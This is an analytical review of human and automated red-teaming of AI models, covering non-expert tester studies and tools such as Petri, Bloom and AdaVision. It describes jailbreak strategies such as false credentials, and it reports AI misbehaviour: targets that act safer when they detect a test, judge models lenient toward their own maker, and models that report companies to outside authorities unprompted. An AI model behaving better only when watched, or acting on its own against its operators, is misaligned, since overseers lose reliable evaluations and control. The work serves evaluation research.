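Ribeiro and Lundberg also wanted to know whether non-experts could test models with more complicated tasks than classifying a comment. They asked one bilingual person with no technical background to test two commercial products from a large software company. The first translated English into Portuguese, and the tester looked for wrong or inconsistent genders, such as the masculine word for "doctor" used to describe someone's wife. The second labelled names in a text, and the tester looked for errors in its "person" label. After seeing some examples, the tester spent 20 minutes on each product, divided between the Dynabench-style interface and AdaTest.

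| | Bugs found without a generator | Bugs found with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 32 |
| Name labels | 0 | 16 |

The translation bugs found with AdaTest were varied. Without AdaTest, the tester combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and their jobs ("My mom is a doctor"). The bugs found with AdaTest covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates, including "The woman with the red dress is my best friend". These counts are better evidence of variety than the number of failures, which can rise just because a tester collects near-duplicates.

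For the name labels, AdaTest helped testers find sentences in which the product labelled organisations, products and animals as people, such as "Nathan the dog likes to spend time at the farm". Nathan is a personal name, and some users might want the product to find it, so whether this is a bug depends on the specification. A non-expert testing alone cannot settle such questions.

These results show that someone without technical training can use the method on translation and word-by-word labels. They come from one person, so they can't show how much a typical non-expert would gain.

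### Seventy-one students and a shopping assistant

Park and colleagues accounted for order effects in their 2026 study of human-agent audit collaboration, their term for dividing testing between a person and several AI components. Each of the 71 testers worked for 12 minutes without AI assistance and 12 minutes with it, and 35 started without assistance while 36 started with it.

The testers were students on a single course at an American university, and most had never done any red-teaming. Park and colleagues chose students to approximate ordinary users who aren't security or red-teaming specialists. However, 46 of the 71 were studying computer science, AI, or software and systems engineering, so most had a technical background, unlike the testers without one in the AdaTest study.

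The target was a shopping assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5, with brief instructions to be helpful and recommend products. Testers tried to make it fail in any of eight ways, such as recommending something dangerous, inventing product details or ignoring a stated budget. In the assisted condition, they could use three components that also ran on Gemini 2.5:

- The *Scenario Generator* suggested three messages to send, each with an attack strategy and a reason. In one example, the shopper's mother can't afford her medication, and the shopper asks which supplements could replace it.
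- The *Detector* read the finished conversation and reported whether the assistant had failed, in which way and how seriously.
- The *Report Generator* drafted the tester's report.

Testers could edit or ignore all of this. In the unassisted condition, they used the same interface but wrote the attacks, spotted the failures and wrote the reports themselves.

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
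|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 248 | 310 |
| Attacks recorded as successful | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per tester | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Testers with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Attack strategies tried per tester | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Kinds of product tried per tester | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure targeted per tester | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The rise in the average success rate is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00045). Thirty testers did better with assistance and six did worse. In the same amount of time, testers recorded 4.6 times as many successes with assistance as without it. That is close to AdaTest's tenfold gain after the gain is reduced to allow for practice. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the targets and definitions of failure were very different.

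The other 35 testers had no success in either condition. Some of them may just have been unlucky, since most people sent only three to five attacks in the assisted session. If every assisted attack had had the same 16.5% chance of success, about 34 of the 71 testers would still have had no success in that session, close to the actual 39. Longer sessions would be needed to tell the unlucky testers from those whom the assistance didn't help.

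Assisted testers sent 25% more attacks and tried 32% more strategies per person, so much of the wider coverage could come from sending more attacks. Some of it also came from the Scenario Generator's instructions to use a different strategy for each of its three suggestions. Still, later attempts usually repeat earlier ideas, and here the number of strategies kept up with the number of attacks, so the suggestions probably added some variety.

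As a group, the unassisted testers tried every strategy, but they tried some only rarely. Two people claimed a professional qualification to get around a restriction, and two asked for private information. With assistance, at least four people tried each strategy. A large crowd may therefore cover the strategies without help, so suggestions would be more useful to a team of three or four testers.

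### Who decided that an attack had succeeded

All of these success rates depend on the testers' own verdicts. No independent person read the conversations to check whether the shopping assistant had failed. After the sessions, Park and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, read each tester's reflections and final report and extract what the tester had concluded. They instructed GPT-5.2 not to judge the attack itself. If the text was ambiguous or described a real problem that the assistant had caused, the attack counted as a success.

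Park and colleagues defend this measure because deciding what counts as a failure is part of the tester's work in their system. They also acknowledge that a higher success rate could reflect a change in the attacks, in how testers interpreted the answers, or both. A tester might see nothing wrong with a reply about supplements until the Detector flags an unproven medical claim. That could be a real failure the tester had missed, or a false alarm the tester believed.

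The source of each attack gives some idea of how much the suggestions themselves contributed.

| Who wrote the attack | Recorded successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, in the unassisted condition | 11 of 248 | 4.4% |
| Tester, in the assisted condition | 17 of 132 | 12.9% |
| Scenario Generator | 34 of 178 | 19.1% |

In the assisted condition, the generated attacks did better than the testers' own, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.165). The difference between the attacks testers wrote themselves with and without assistance was larger, with the assisted testers doing better (p = 0.004). Park and colleagues suggest that testers learned from the suggestions. One student said that after getting the hang of it, it was much easier to come up with their own attacks.

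That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. Testers chose whether to use the suggestions, and those who preferred to write their own may have been better at it. The Detector also assessed the attacks that people wrote themselves, so it could have raised their recorded success rate even if the attacks were no better. Because the assisted condition switched on all three components, the experiment can't separate learning from a change in how success was judged. A third condition with the Scenario Generator but no Detector would have helped, and so would raters who didn't know which condition each conversation came from.

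### Suggestions that start a search and suggestions that narrow it

In the assisted condition, 33 of the 71 testers used only generated attacks, 21 used none, and 17 mixed generated attacks with their own. In the survey afterwards, 24 said the suggestions led them to consider attacks they might not have imagined. Ten said their own attacks were more creative or more effective.

One student found the suggestions very helpful as a starting point but less useful once they had a clear direction. Six people described anchoring, in which an early example limits what a person tries afterwards. One of them had started writing attacks in the style of the generated ones. Another wondered whether seeing examples early "might have constrained my thought process".

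Anchoring is easy to miss in the results because it can raise success while reducing originality. A tester who copies the form of a successful attack will probably succeed more often but find more of the same fault. Anchoring could also make testers' work more alike, which would weaken a main reason for recruiting many people. Park and colleagues leave this question for later research.

The risk is greater here because Gemini both wrote the suggestions and ran the shopping assistant, so the two may have had the same blind spots. A simple precaution is to have testers write a few attacks before they see any suggestions. The half of the group who began unassisted effectively did this, though nobody designed the order for that purpose.

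### How testers used the Detector's verdicts

The Detector reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attacks, or 89%. The testers judged 51 of the attacks successful. If the testers were right, at least 224 of the 275 reports were false alarms, an extreme case of the problem judge models have when real failures are rare.

Yet testers seldom changed the Detector's labels. In the 275 cases it flagged, they entered the same type of failure 264 times and the same severity 222 times. They rated 133 assisted attacks (43%) "High" or "Critical", compared with 14% of unassisted ones. At least 82 of those 133 did not count as successful based on the testers' own reflections and reports.

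These figures are hard to reconcile. Some testers may have used the labels to record what an attack was aiming at, whether or not it worked. Others may have left the Detector's entries in place because changing them took effort. GPT-5.2 may also have missed some successes when it extracted the verdicts. Unassisted testers also gave high ratings to at least 24 attacks that didn't count as successes, so assistance isn't the only cause of the mismatch. A team that sorted its findings by severity would therefore rely partly on labels that nobody had carefully considered.

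The 96% agreement on the type of failure could mean that testers deferred to the Detector, but two careful readers might also agree that often on clear cases. Park and colleagues could check by running the Detector on the unassisted conversations, whose testers never saw its output. If agreement there were much lower, the difference would roughly measure the Detector's influence.

The reports are clearer evidence of over-acceptance. Testers submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Assisted reports had a median length of 52 words, against 16 for unassisted ones, so a manager would probably take them for more careful work. One student said that with the AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The Report Generator also took the Detector's verdict as input, so an error in that verdict could pass into the draft and then into the official record.

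Students disagreed about whether the Detector helped. One said it had caught several safety failures they would have missed, while others complained that it reported too much and flagged safe conversations. Both could be true of a program that flags almost everything, but someone then has to reject its false alarms, which is the part of the work testers did least.

Park and colleagues distinguish giving people material to reason with from reasoning for them. With the Scenario Generator's suggestions, testers still had to make a choice and read an answer, whereas the Detector and the Report Generator gave them a finished conclusion to approve. The distinction is useful, although the anchored testers show that suggestions can also replace some of a person's thinking. An interface could at least collect the tester's verdict before showing the Detector's, though the study didn't test that arrangement.

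### Failures that experts miss

A team might want non-expert testers even if they were slower than experts, as long as they found different things. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to use what ordinary users know from their own lives. Their testers examined Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text, so the details differ from tests of a language model. The tool shows the images from two prompts side by side, offers examples from earlier expert audits, and lets testers see which subjects other people have covered. It has no AI-generated suggestions.

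Forty-five students, from fields including engineering, design and public policy, tested the model for 40 minutes and could then discuss their findings in an online forum for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which involved comparing prompts. One student looked at images of "Pakistani people" and saw nothing wrong until they put them beside images of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The student, who came from Pakistan, reported the difference as unfair to people like them.

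Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI for a living reviewed the results and found them useful. One said, "I learned so much just from skimming through all these reports". This is some evidence that non-experts can teach professionals something new. But the practitioners hadn't tested the same model, so it's unclear what they would have found in 40 minutes.

The reports also followed expert work fairly closely. Students who looked at more of the expert examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried (correlation 0.77), but they often submitted direct variations on those examples. After seeing a comparison of professional and unprofessional hairstyles, one student reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. The tool highlighted neglected subjects, which led one student to look at disability. Even so, 69% of the 205 tags that students used to name the affected group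 were for race or gender, which expert audits also cover.

In an earlier study, Deng and colleagues watched 11 members of the public, aged 18 to 80, think aloud as they tested the same kind of model. Most did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to. When they did, they found more to comment on, for example in images of places where they had lived. A team that recruits people for their knowledge therefore needs to ask them to use it.

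Knowing a subject well can even hinder testing. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) examines more than 17,000 messages that teachers, their peers and end users sent to educational chatbots. The teachers had built the chatbots and knew their subject and purpose, but did not know how to test them. End users sometimes got a chatbot to give them an answer it should have helped them work out. In 92% of those cases, the chatbot's instructions already forbade direct answers. The teachers had written that rule but had not tried to break it. According to the study, a teacher testing a chatbot naturally behaves like a cooperative student rather than one looking for a shortcut.

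The 92% shows that the rule could fail, but not how often it did, and the figure would be unremarkable if nearly all the chatbots had such a rule. As a remedy, the study proposes giving teachers a list of misuses that end users actually attempted, such as getting the chatbot to ghostwrite an assignment, and having the teachers hold one test conversation for each. CheckList's list of capabilities helped its testers in much the same way.

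None of these studies gave experts and non-experts the same testing task with enough people to show which faults each group finds. The AdaTest++ study included people with different amounts of experience, but only three worked on each task. A proper comparison would also need a second group of experts, because any two groups will find some different failures, as Bhatt and colleagues' five testers did with a single detector. It could then show whether ten non-experts add more new faults to what the first experts found than ten more experts would. The political comments suggest that non-experts might add more when a fault affects a group that none of the experts belong to.

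### Whether non-experts judge well

Most of the evidence on judgment is discouraging or indirect. When people spoke for the other political side, its members accepted their comments only half as often, and Park and colleagues' students mostly left the Detector's labels and the drafted reports unchanged. Neither study gave experts the same task, so experts may have the same weaknesses.

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compared people with different levels of expertise, but on an exam they took with an AI assistant's help. Experts mainly used the assistant to check their own answers, and were more likely to recognise and ignore its invented claims. Other participants used it to learn about questions they were unsure of, and often missed the invented claims. The expertise that mattered was in the exam's subject. By analogy, a nurse with no training in machine learning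 might judge a medical chatbot's answers better than an engineer, though the study didn't test this.

WeAudit provides the most favourable evidence. Deng and colleagues recruited 84 crowdworkers to check the students' reports. On average, 80% of a report's readers said they could understand why its writer found the images harmful. That is a fairly easy standard to meet, because a reader can understand an argument and still disagree with it. When readers did not understand a report, it was usually because the writing was unclear. The researchers and the crowdworkers found dozens of reports hard to interpret.

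For a few reports, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the crowdworkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that students from groups poorly represented among the crowdworkers wrote these reports. A majority vote would discard the kind of findings that a team hoped to get from more varied testers. The forum showed such disagreements more clearly. Seventeen students posted 62 comments there, including reasoned objections. One student argued that images of an angry person and angry women had similar expressions and styles, and so were less biased than the report claimed.

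Having other people judge what testers find can reduce the burden on testers. In *STAR* (2024), 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model, and separate annotators then rated each conversation. If two annotators differed by two or more steps on the rating scale, an arbitrator read their reasons and gave another rating. Some people did more than one of these jobs, but never on the same conversation.

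Park and colleagues' success rates would be much easier to interpret if they had used a procedure like this. The procedure would need many more people, and the raters would need to include members of the groups the tests concern. The four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to know how each finding had come about, and one asked who had taken part. They all worked for or with a single e-commerce company, but other teams would need the same information to tell whether a verdict came from the tester, the Detector or someone in the affected group.

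## How steered testing compares with fully automated test generation

The students in Park and colleagues' study left most of the Detector's verdicts and draft reports unchanged, so a team might ask what it would lose by removing the tester. In several tools, models now write the tests, hold the conversations and grade the answers, while a person only sets up the run and reads the results. These tools run far more tests than a person could, but studies seldom compare the two under comparable conditions.

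### How much a person still does

Automation can leave people with very different amounts of work:

- *Choosing each test.* In AdaTest, no test joins a topic until the tester has read and accepted it.
- *Writing the instructions for a run.* Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool from the company that makes the Claude models. A person describes a scenario in a few sentences, and models do the rest until there are transcripts to read.
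- *Checking a sample.* The UK AI Security Institute advises evaluators to read at least a few transcripts themselves. People can also check the tests instead of the answers. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HEV Generative Sandbox*, had a model write 6,000 questions in fields such as law and medicine, screened them by hand and kept 5,966. Another model then judged the answers.
- *Reading the report.* With Komoravolu and Mrini's *Agent-Testing Agent* (2026), a developer answers some questions, approves a list of suspected weaknesses and receives a written report.

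Reducing human work allows larger runs but removes checks. An AdaTest user rejects an invalid test in a second or two. In an automated run of thousands of tests, an invalid test ends up in the report unless the judge model rejects it or someone reads its transcript.

### Early automated testing

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. People wrote the instructions but did not pick the questions. The researchers also trained the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a question drew an offensive reply. This made successful questions more common but less varied, much as hill climbing tends to keep a search on one subject.

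Later that year, Perez, Ringer and colleagues used models to write 154 complete test sets for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each question had a label marking the answer that would show a particular behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. That agreement is high enough to test for a behaviour that a model shows half the time, but if the behaviour is rare, wrong labels could produce most of the apparent failures.

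*AART* (2023), short for AI-assisted red-teaming, puts more human knowledge into the set-up. A person writes a reusable recipe that covers, for example, kinds of harm, parts of the world and uses of the product, and a language model turns combinations of these into test prompts. The recipe works rather like a CheckList template that a model fills in. It makes coverage more predictable, but the tests are likely to miss any subject it leaves out.

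### How Petri runs an audit

A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. One published seed describes a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. The patient should seem possibly paranoid but say nothing clearly implausible.

1. An auditor model reads the seed and invents the details, such as the patient's illness. It writes the target model's standing instructions and the first message.
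2. The target model answers, and the auditor replies in character. The auditor can also invent software tools for the target to use and make up their results, so the target may seem to be searching a company's files when no files exist.
3. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judge model quotes the important passages, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of qualities, such as deceiving the user or encouraging a delusion.
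5. A person sorts the transcripts by score, reads the most interesting ones and revises the seeds.

An AdaTest user redirects the search after every few suggestions. In Petri, the auditor redirects the search within each conversation, and the person intervenes only between runs. The judge uses the same scoring guide for every seed, so it can also flag a fault in a transcript that the seed's author had not thought of.

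Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds but used fewer auditors and judges. The table compares the two published runs.

| | Petri, October 2025 | Petri 2.0, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 111 | 181 |
| Models used as auditors | 5 | 2 |
| Transcripts for each target model | 555 | 362 |
| Models used as judges | 5 | 3 |
| Judge verdicts for each target model | 2,775 | 1,086 |

The larger totals come partly from repetition. The 2,775 verdicts come from judging 555 conversations five times each, and those conversations cover only 111 scenarios. Still, transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments). A 20,000-token transcript has about 15,000 words and takes about an hour to read, so reading all 555 would take one person about 14 working weeks. In practice, the judge's verdicts therefore determine which failures people see.

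Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The current version has more than 170 seeds and 38 qualities to score, and allows up to 30 turns per conversation, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. A full run typically takes a few hours. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute relies heavily on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

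### Where Petri goes wrong

Some errors come from the auditor. Early versions asked leading questions or stopped after one refusal. Others pushed the target so much that its behaviour no longer counted as spontaneous. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused its own role with the target's in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Anthropic reduced these problems by revising the auditor's instructions but did not eliminate them.

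The auditor's messages also differ from real chat messages, using the word "curious" 233 times as often and containing 5.8 times as many questions per message. A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, and so look safer than it is.

Petri 2.0 used two methods to make its tests more realistic. A filter model prompted the auditor to rewrite implausible messages, and researchers revised the seeds by hand. With both methods, the rate at which Claude targets' output mentioned being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone cut it by 37.2% and the revised seeds alone by 21.7%. These figures count only suspicions stated in the output.

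Making the scenarios more realistic also made the opportunity to misbehave harder to find among routine material, and some target models missed it. A lower score for acting without permission may therefore mean only that the target did not detect the opportunity. In the current version, the filter is off by default.

Judge models also make errors. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 gave itself and two other OpenAI models milder scores than the other judges did. o4-mini tended to give scores of either 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models and recommends reading a representative sample of transcripts.

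In one of Anthropic's case studies, Petri produced a surprising behaviour and ran the follow-up tests, but people came up with the explanations. In some simulated companies, target models reported wrongdoing to outside authorities without being asked. Researchers read transcripts from one Claude model, suspected four causes and had Petri vary each of them. Models reported more often when they had been told to act independently and when the company's leaders were implicated. They also sometimes reported a company for putting clean water into the ocean, which the scenario explicitly described as safe. This suggests that the models were partly responding to narrative cues.

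### How Bloom measures a single behaviour

Petri searches widely for behaviour that might be worrying. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a companion tool that estimates how often a known behaviour appears. The user describes the behaviour, and models expand the description, invent scenarios, play them out with the target and score the results. The main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

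The published run tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. As with steered tests, the failure rate in these conversations isn't the rate that users would see.

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1. They also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from models given hidden instructions to behave oddly, for instance by flattering users. It did so for nine of ten odd behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one.

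These checks show that Bloom can detect strong tendencies, but not how many of its flags would be real for a rare behaviour, because the 40 transcripts came from across the range of scores. Bloom's results also depend heavily on which model conducts the conversations. One hidden instruction made the target increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. With most models conducting, the instructed and ordinary targets differed by about six points, but with GPT-5 they differed by only one. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean either that the target behaves well or that the model testing it is poor at bringing out the behaviour.

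Meridian Labs has since built Bloom into Petri. In *Petri Bloom*, models also take over the person's task of writing the seeds, working from a description of the behaviour.

### Ten annotators and a testing agent

Komoravolu and Mrini had people and models test the same two systems, one that plans trips and one that writes Wikipedia-style articles. Ten professional annotators each invented three users per system, held a conversation as each one, scored it and noted what went wrong. The automated tester, the Agent-Testing Agent, used the same scoring guides. It first read the system's code, interviewed the developer and searched the web for faults in similar systems. It then listed suspected weaknesses and tested each with three invented users.

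The agent adjusts the difficulty of its tests as it goes. Each test has a difficulty d from 1 to 10, starting at 5.5, and a judge scores the conversation s from 1 to 10, where a higher score means that the system did better. The agent then calculates

q = d + 3 × (2σ((s − 5.5)/2) − 1)

and keeps q between 1 and 10. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which limits any change to less than three points. The next difficulty is a weighted average of all the values of q so far, with weights e^(−|s − 5.5|/3), so tests with middling scores count most.

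If the first test scores 8, q is 7.2, which becomes the difficulty of the second test. If that test scores 4, its q is 6.1, and the weighted average sets the difficulty of the third test at about 6.5. Hill climbing in AdaTest keeps moving toward clear failures, whereas this procedure searches for the difficulty at which the system begins to do poorly.

The table shows some of the results for the trip planner.

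| Suspected weakness | Annotators who reported it, out of 10 | Planner's score from the agent, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or contradicting earlier details | 7 | 7.2 |
| Tone | 5 | Not tested |
| Handling the user's constraints | 5 | 6.3 |
| Unsafe or illegal requests | None | 5.8 |
| Returning to the subject after a digression | None | 8.7 |
| Nonsensical input | None | 8.7 |
| Contradictory constraints | None | 8.9 |

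Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that the agent found more varied and more severe failures than the annotators, although they write in the same sentence of their summary that it matched them on severity. The table doesn't support the claim about variety very well. Scores of 8.7 and 8.9 mean that the planner largely coped with the possible weaknesses that the agent tested, so these tests add useful coverage but few failures. The article writer's score of 3.5 for contradictory constraints looks more like a real fault that the annotators missed. Komoravolu and Mrini report no human check of the agent's findings, and the same model wrote and judged the tests.

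The annotators, for their part, noticed problems with tone in both systems, which the agent did not detect in either.

The comparison is fair in some respects, since the agent and the annotators both used invented users and the same scoring guides. But the agent had also seen the code and questioned the developer, while the annotators worked through a chat window. Their average scores were close (3.83 from the annotators and 3.67 from the agent for the planner, 3.66 and 3.87 for the article writer), but they held different conversations, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed about the same one.

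The agent's scores also depended heavily on its setup. Without the code and the web search, its score for the article writer's citations fell from 6.0 to 1.7, while its score for keeping track of context rose from 4.3 to 8.5. Komoravolu and Mrini take this as evidence that the research steps improve the tests. But there were only three tests per weakness, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

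The paper reports a cost of $1,600 for the annotators and about $3 for a run. The $1,600 covers tests of both systems, but the $3 covers only one, so $800 is the fairer figure for the annotators. The $3 also doesn't match the paper's token prices, which are printed per thousand tokens and imply roughly $90 to $140 a run. If "thousand" is a mistake for "million", a run costs about 9 to 14 cents.

The run is much cheaper than the annotators at any of these prices, but the comparison leaves out the developer's time. An hour of that time, at the annotators' rate of $20, would cost more than six of the $3 runs. The paper also doesn't report how many real faults each method found per dollar.

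### AdaVision and Domino

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) offers a better-controlled comparison, using image classifiers. It adapts AdaTest to images in a tool called AdaVision. The tester names a topic, such as a banana on a kitchen counter, and AdaVision retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion. The tester marks the classifier's answers as right or wrong, and AdaVision then retrieves images similar to the failures. The paper compares AdaVision with Domino, an automatic method that groups a classifier's errors on an existing test set and writes a caption for each group.

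They took 30 topics from each method, five for each of six kinds of object. For every topic that made sense, they retrieved new images matching its description and labelled 50 of them. This is a good test because a topic that describes a real fault should produce failures on new images too.

| Average failure rate on new images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a photo of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
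| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The classifiers failed two to four times as often on AdaVision's topics as on Domino's. The testers had searched only for failures in ViT-H/14, but the topics they found also exposed failures in ResNet-50.

The table makes Domino look better than it was, because Gao and colleagues left out captions that made no sense or failed to mention the object. These made up 61.6% of the captions from one captioning method and 33.3% from the other. One was "a photo of skiing at sandal". Even a sensible caption could miss the cause of the errors. For example, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" described one group of images well, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched the caption.

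Other choices favoured AdaVision. Gao and colleagues used the five topics with the most failures from each session, and a member of their team ran the sessions for two of the objects. AdaVision could also search billions of images, while Domino had only the errors in one test set. AdaVision's advantage therefore reflects the larger search as well as the person steering it. Current models would probably write better captions, so the share of nonsensical ones is out of date.

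In a separate study, 40 people with training in machine learning used both AdaVision and a reduced version without its suggestions, automatic labels or search for images similar to earlier failures. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct bugs with the full tool, compared with one person with the reduced version. A person steered the search in both cases, so the study shows how much the tool helps people but doesn't show how much their steering contributes.

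None of these studies compares a tester with a current automated auditor when both have the same language model and the same amount of human time, and independent raters check the results. The 71-student study compared generated attacks with ones the students wrote themselves, but the students judged their own results.

### Real failures per hour of human time

An invented example shows what a comparison of the two methods would depend on. A tester reads 150 suggestions an hour, including the time spent deciding where to search next. An automated pipeline takes a person two hours to set up and runs 2,000 short tests. Its judge flags 90% of the real failures and 5% of the other tests, and the person then spends 30 seconds checking each flagged test.

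With a weak target model, 20% of the suggestions the tester reads are real failures, compared with 10% of the tests from the automated pipeline. With a strong target, the shares are 5% and 1%. The tester's share is higher because the tester steers generation toward likely failures.

| | Weak target | Strong target |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's real failures per hour | 150 × 0.20 = 30 | 150 × 0.05 = 7.5 |
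| Real failures that the pipeline flags | 200 × 0.90 = 180 | 20 × 0.90 = 18 |
| False alarms | 1,800 × 0.05 = 90 | 1,980 × 0.05 = 99 |
| Human hours for set-up and checking | 2 + 270/120 = 4.25 | 2 + 117/120 = 2.98 |
| Pipeline's real failures per hour | 42 | 6.1 |

The pipeline finds far more real failures per hour of a person's time than steered testing does on the weak target, and slightly fewer on the strong one. With a larger run of 20,000 tests, it would find more on the strong target too. The person would check 1,170 flags in 11.75 hours, including set-up, and 180 of them would be real failures, or 15.3 an hour.

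In general, the pipeline's rate is

R = Nsπ / (H + cN(sπ + f(1 − π)))

N is the number of tests, π is the share that expose real failures, s is the share of those that the judge flags, and f is the share of the other tests that it flags. H is the set-up time, and c is the time needed to check one flag. As N grows, the set-up time matters less, and R approaches the share of flags that are real, divided by c. For the strong target, that limit is 0.154 × 120, or about 18.5 real failures an hour.

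A better judge can raise that limit, but more computing can't. If f were 1%, nearly half the flags would be real and the limit would be about 57 an hour. If f were 15%, only 5.7% would be real and the limit would be 6.9 an hour, so the tester would outperform the pipeline however many tests it ran. Invalid tests also raise f.

A team can avoid the checking by reporting everything the judge flags. In the example with 2,000 tests and a strong target, the person would then spend two hours and deliver a report with 117 entries, of which 18 are real failures, or nine an hour. But the developers would have to do the checking instead to find the 99 entries that are wrong.

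Long conversations shift the balance towards automation, because a person can read one faster than they can conduct one. If checking a flagged conversation takes five minutes and conducting one takes 12, the pipeline's limit with the same judge and the strong target falls to about 1.8 real failures an hour. A tester who conducts five conversations an hour and finds a failure in one of every 20 would find only 0.25 an hour. Longer conversations also raise the computing bill, and Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists capping the number of turns as one of the two main ways to control it.

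A team that tests ten models with the same seeds also does the set-up work only once. There is little data on how much work set-up takes, but Anthropic gives one example. Researchers had spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on how far models rely on their written reasoning. A few months later they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes, probably partly because they already knew what they wanted to build.

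Like failures per minute, all these rates count failures and not distinct faults.

### The case for automation

Some faults appear only after many turns or in a small share of conversations. Bloom's sabotage test runs for 15 turns, and the published run included 300 such conversations per target model. No team of testers would repeat that for 16 models. But extra conversations help much less when they are variations on one idea, and the variety of Petri's conversations still depends heavily on its seeds. Automated persona methods may add some variety.

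A team can also repeat an automated run whenever it changes the target model. This is an advantage over human testing, where results depend heavily on who does the testing, as Bhatt and colleagues found. However, the repetition is only approximate, because Bloom can generate new scenarios each time and its results depend on its settings.

Gupta and colleagues tested how much the settings of an automated test affected the ranking of four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when judging. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when every ranking is identical and near 0 when the rankings have little in common. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they varied the amount of reasoning by the model running the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting,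 but the order of the other three changed. A team that compares versions therefore needs to keep the auditor, judge and settings fixed.

Automation also spares people from writing harmful requests, a task some practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study found uncomfortable. But someone still has to read the results, and sorting transcripts by score puts the worst ones first. Petri's judge quotes the passages behind its scores, so a reader can often check a score without reading the whole conversation.

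### The case for keeping a tester

Steering helps most when people disagree about what the target should do. Anthropic accepts that reasonable people will define misaligned behaviour differently. It thinks models that report wrongdoing could in principle prevent serious harm, but that such reporting is generally inappropriate for current systems. An automated pipeline applies one view to every transcript, whereas a tester can stop at a doubtful case, mark it "Not sure" and ask what the product is for.

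People can at least inspect a written scoring guide, whereas a tester's standards may drift unnoticed during a session. As a compromise, Anthropic recommends that people review a small set of transcripts and adjust the scoring guide before the large run. This works well when the small set contains the difficult cases, but some will turn up only later.

Testers also have knowledge that the auditor lacks, as in the annotators' complaints about tone and the WeAudit student's report on images of Pakistani people. Teams can give the auditor some of this knowledge in advance. For instance, Meridian Labs lets users supply folders of reference material and testing methods. This helps when people can describe what they know beforehand, but the student noticed the problem only while testing.

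The argument about unforeseen faults is less settled. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios and research directions, and that people should set the goals and select the seeds. Newer models may well do better, and Petri Bloom already has models write the scenarios. Petri's judge also scores a general category for anything that needs attention, so it can catch a fault that nobody had named.

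That category only helps if the judge flags the behaviour as unusual. If the auditor, the target and the judge share a blind spot, the transcript gets a low score and nobody reads it. A person can guard against this most directly by reading a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts.
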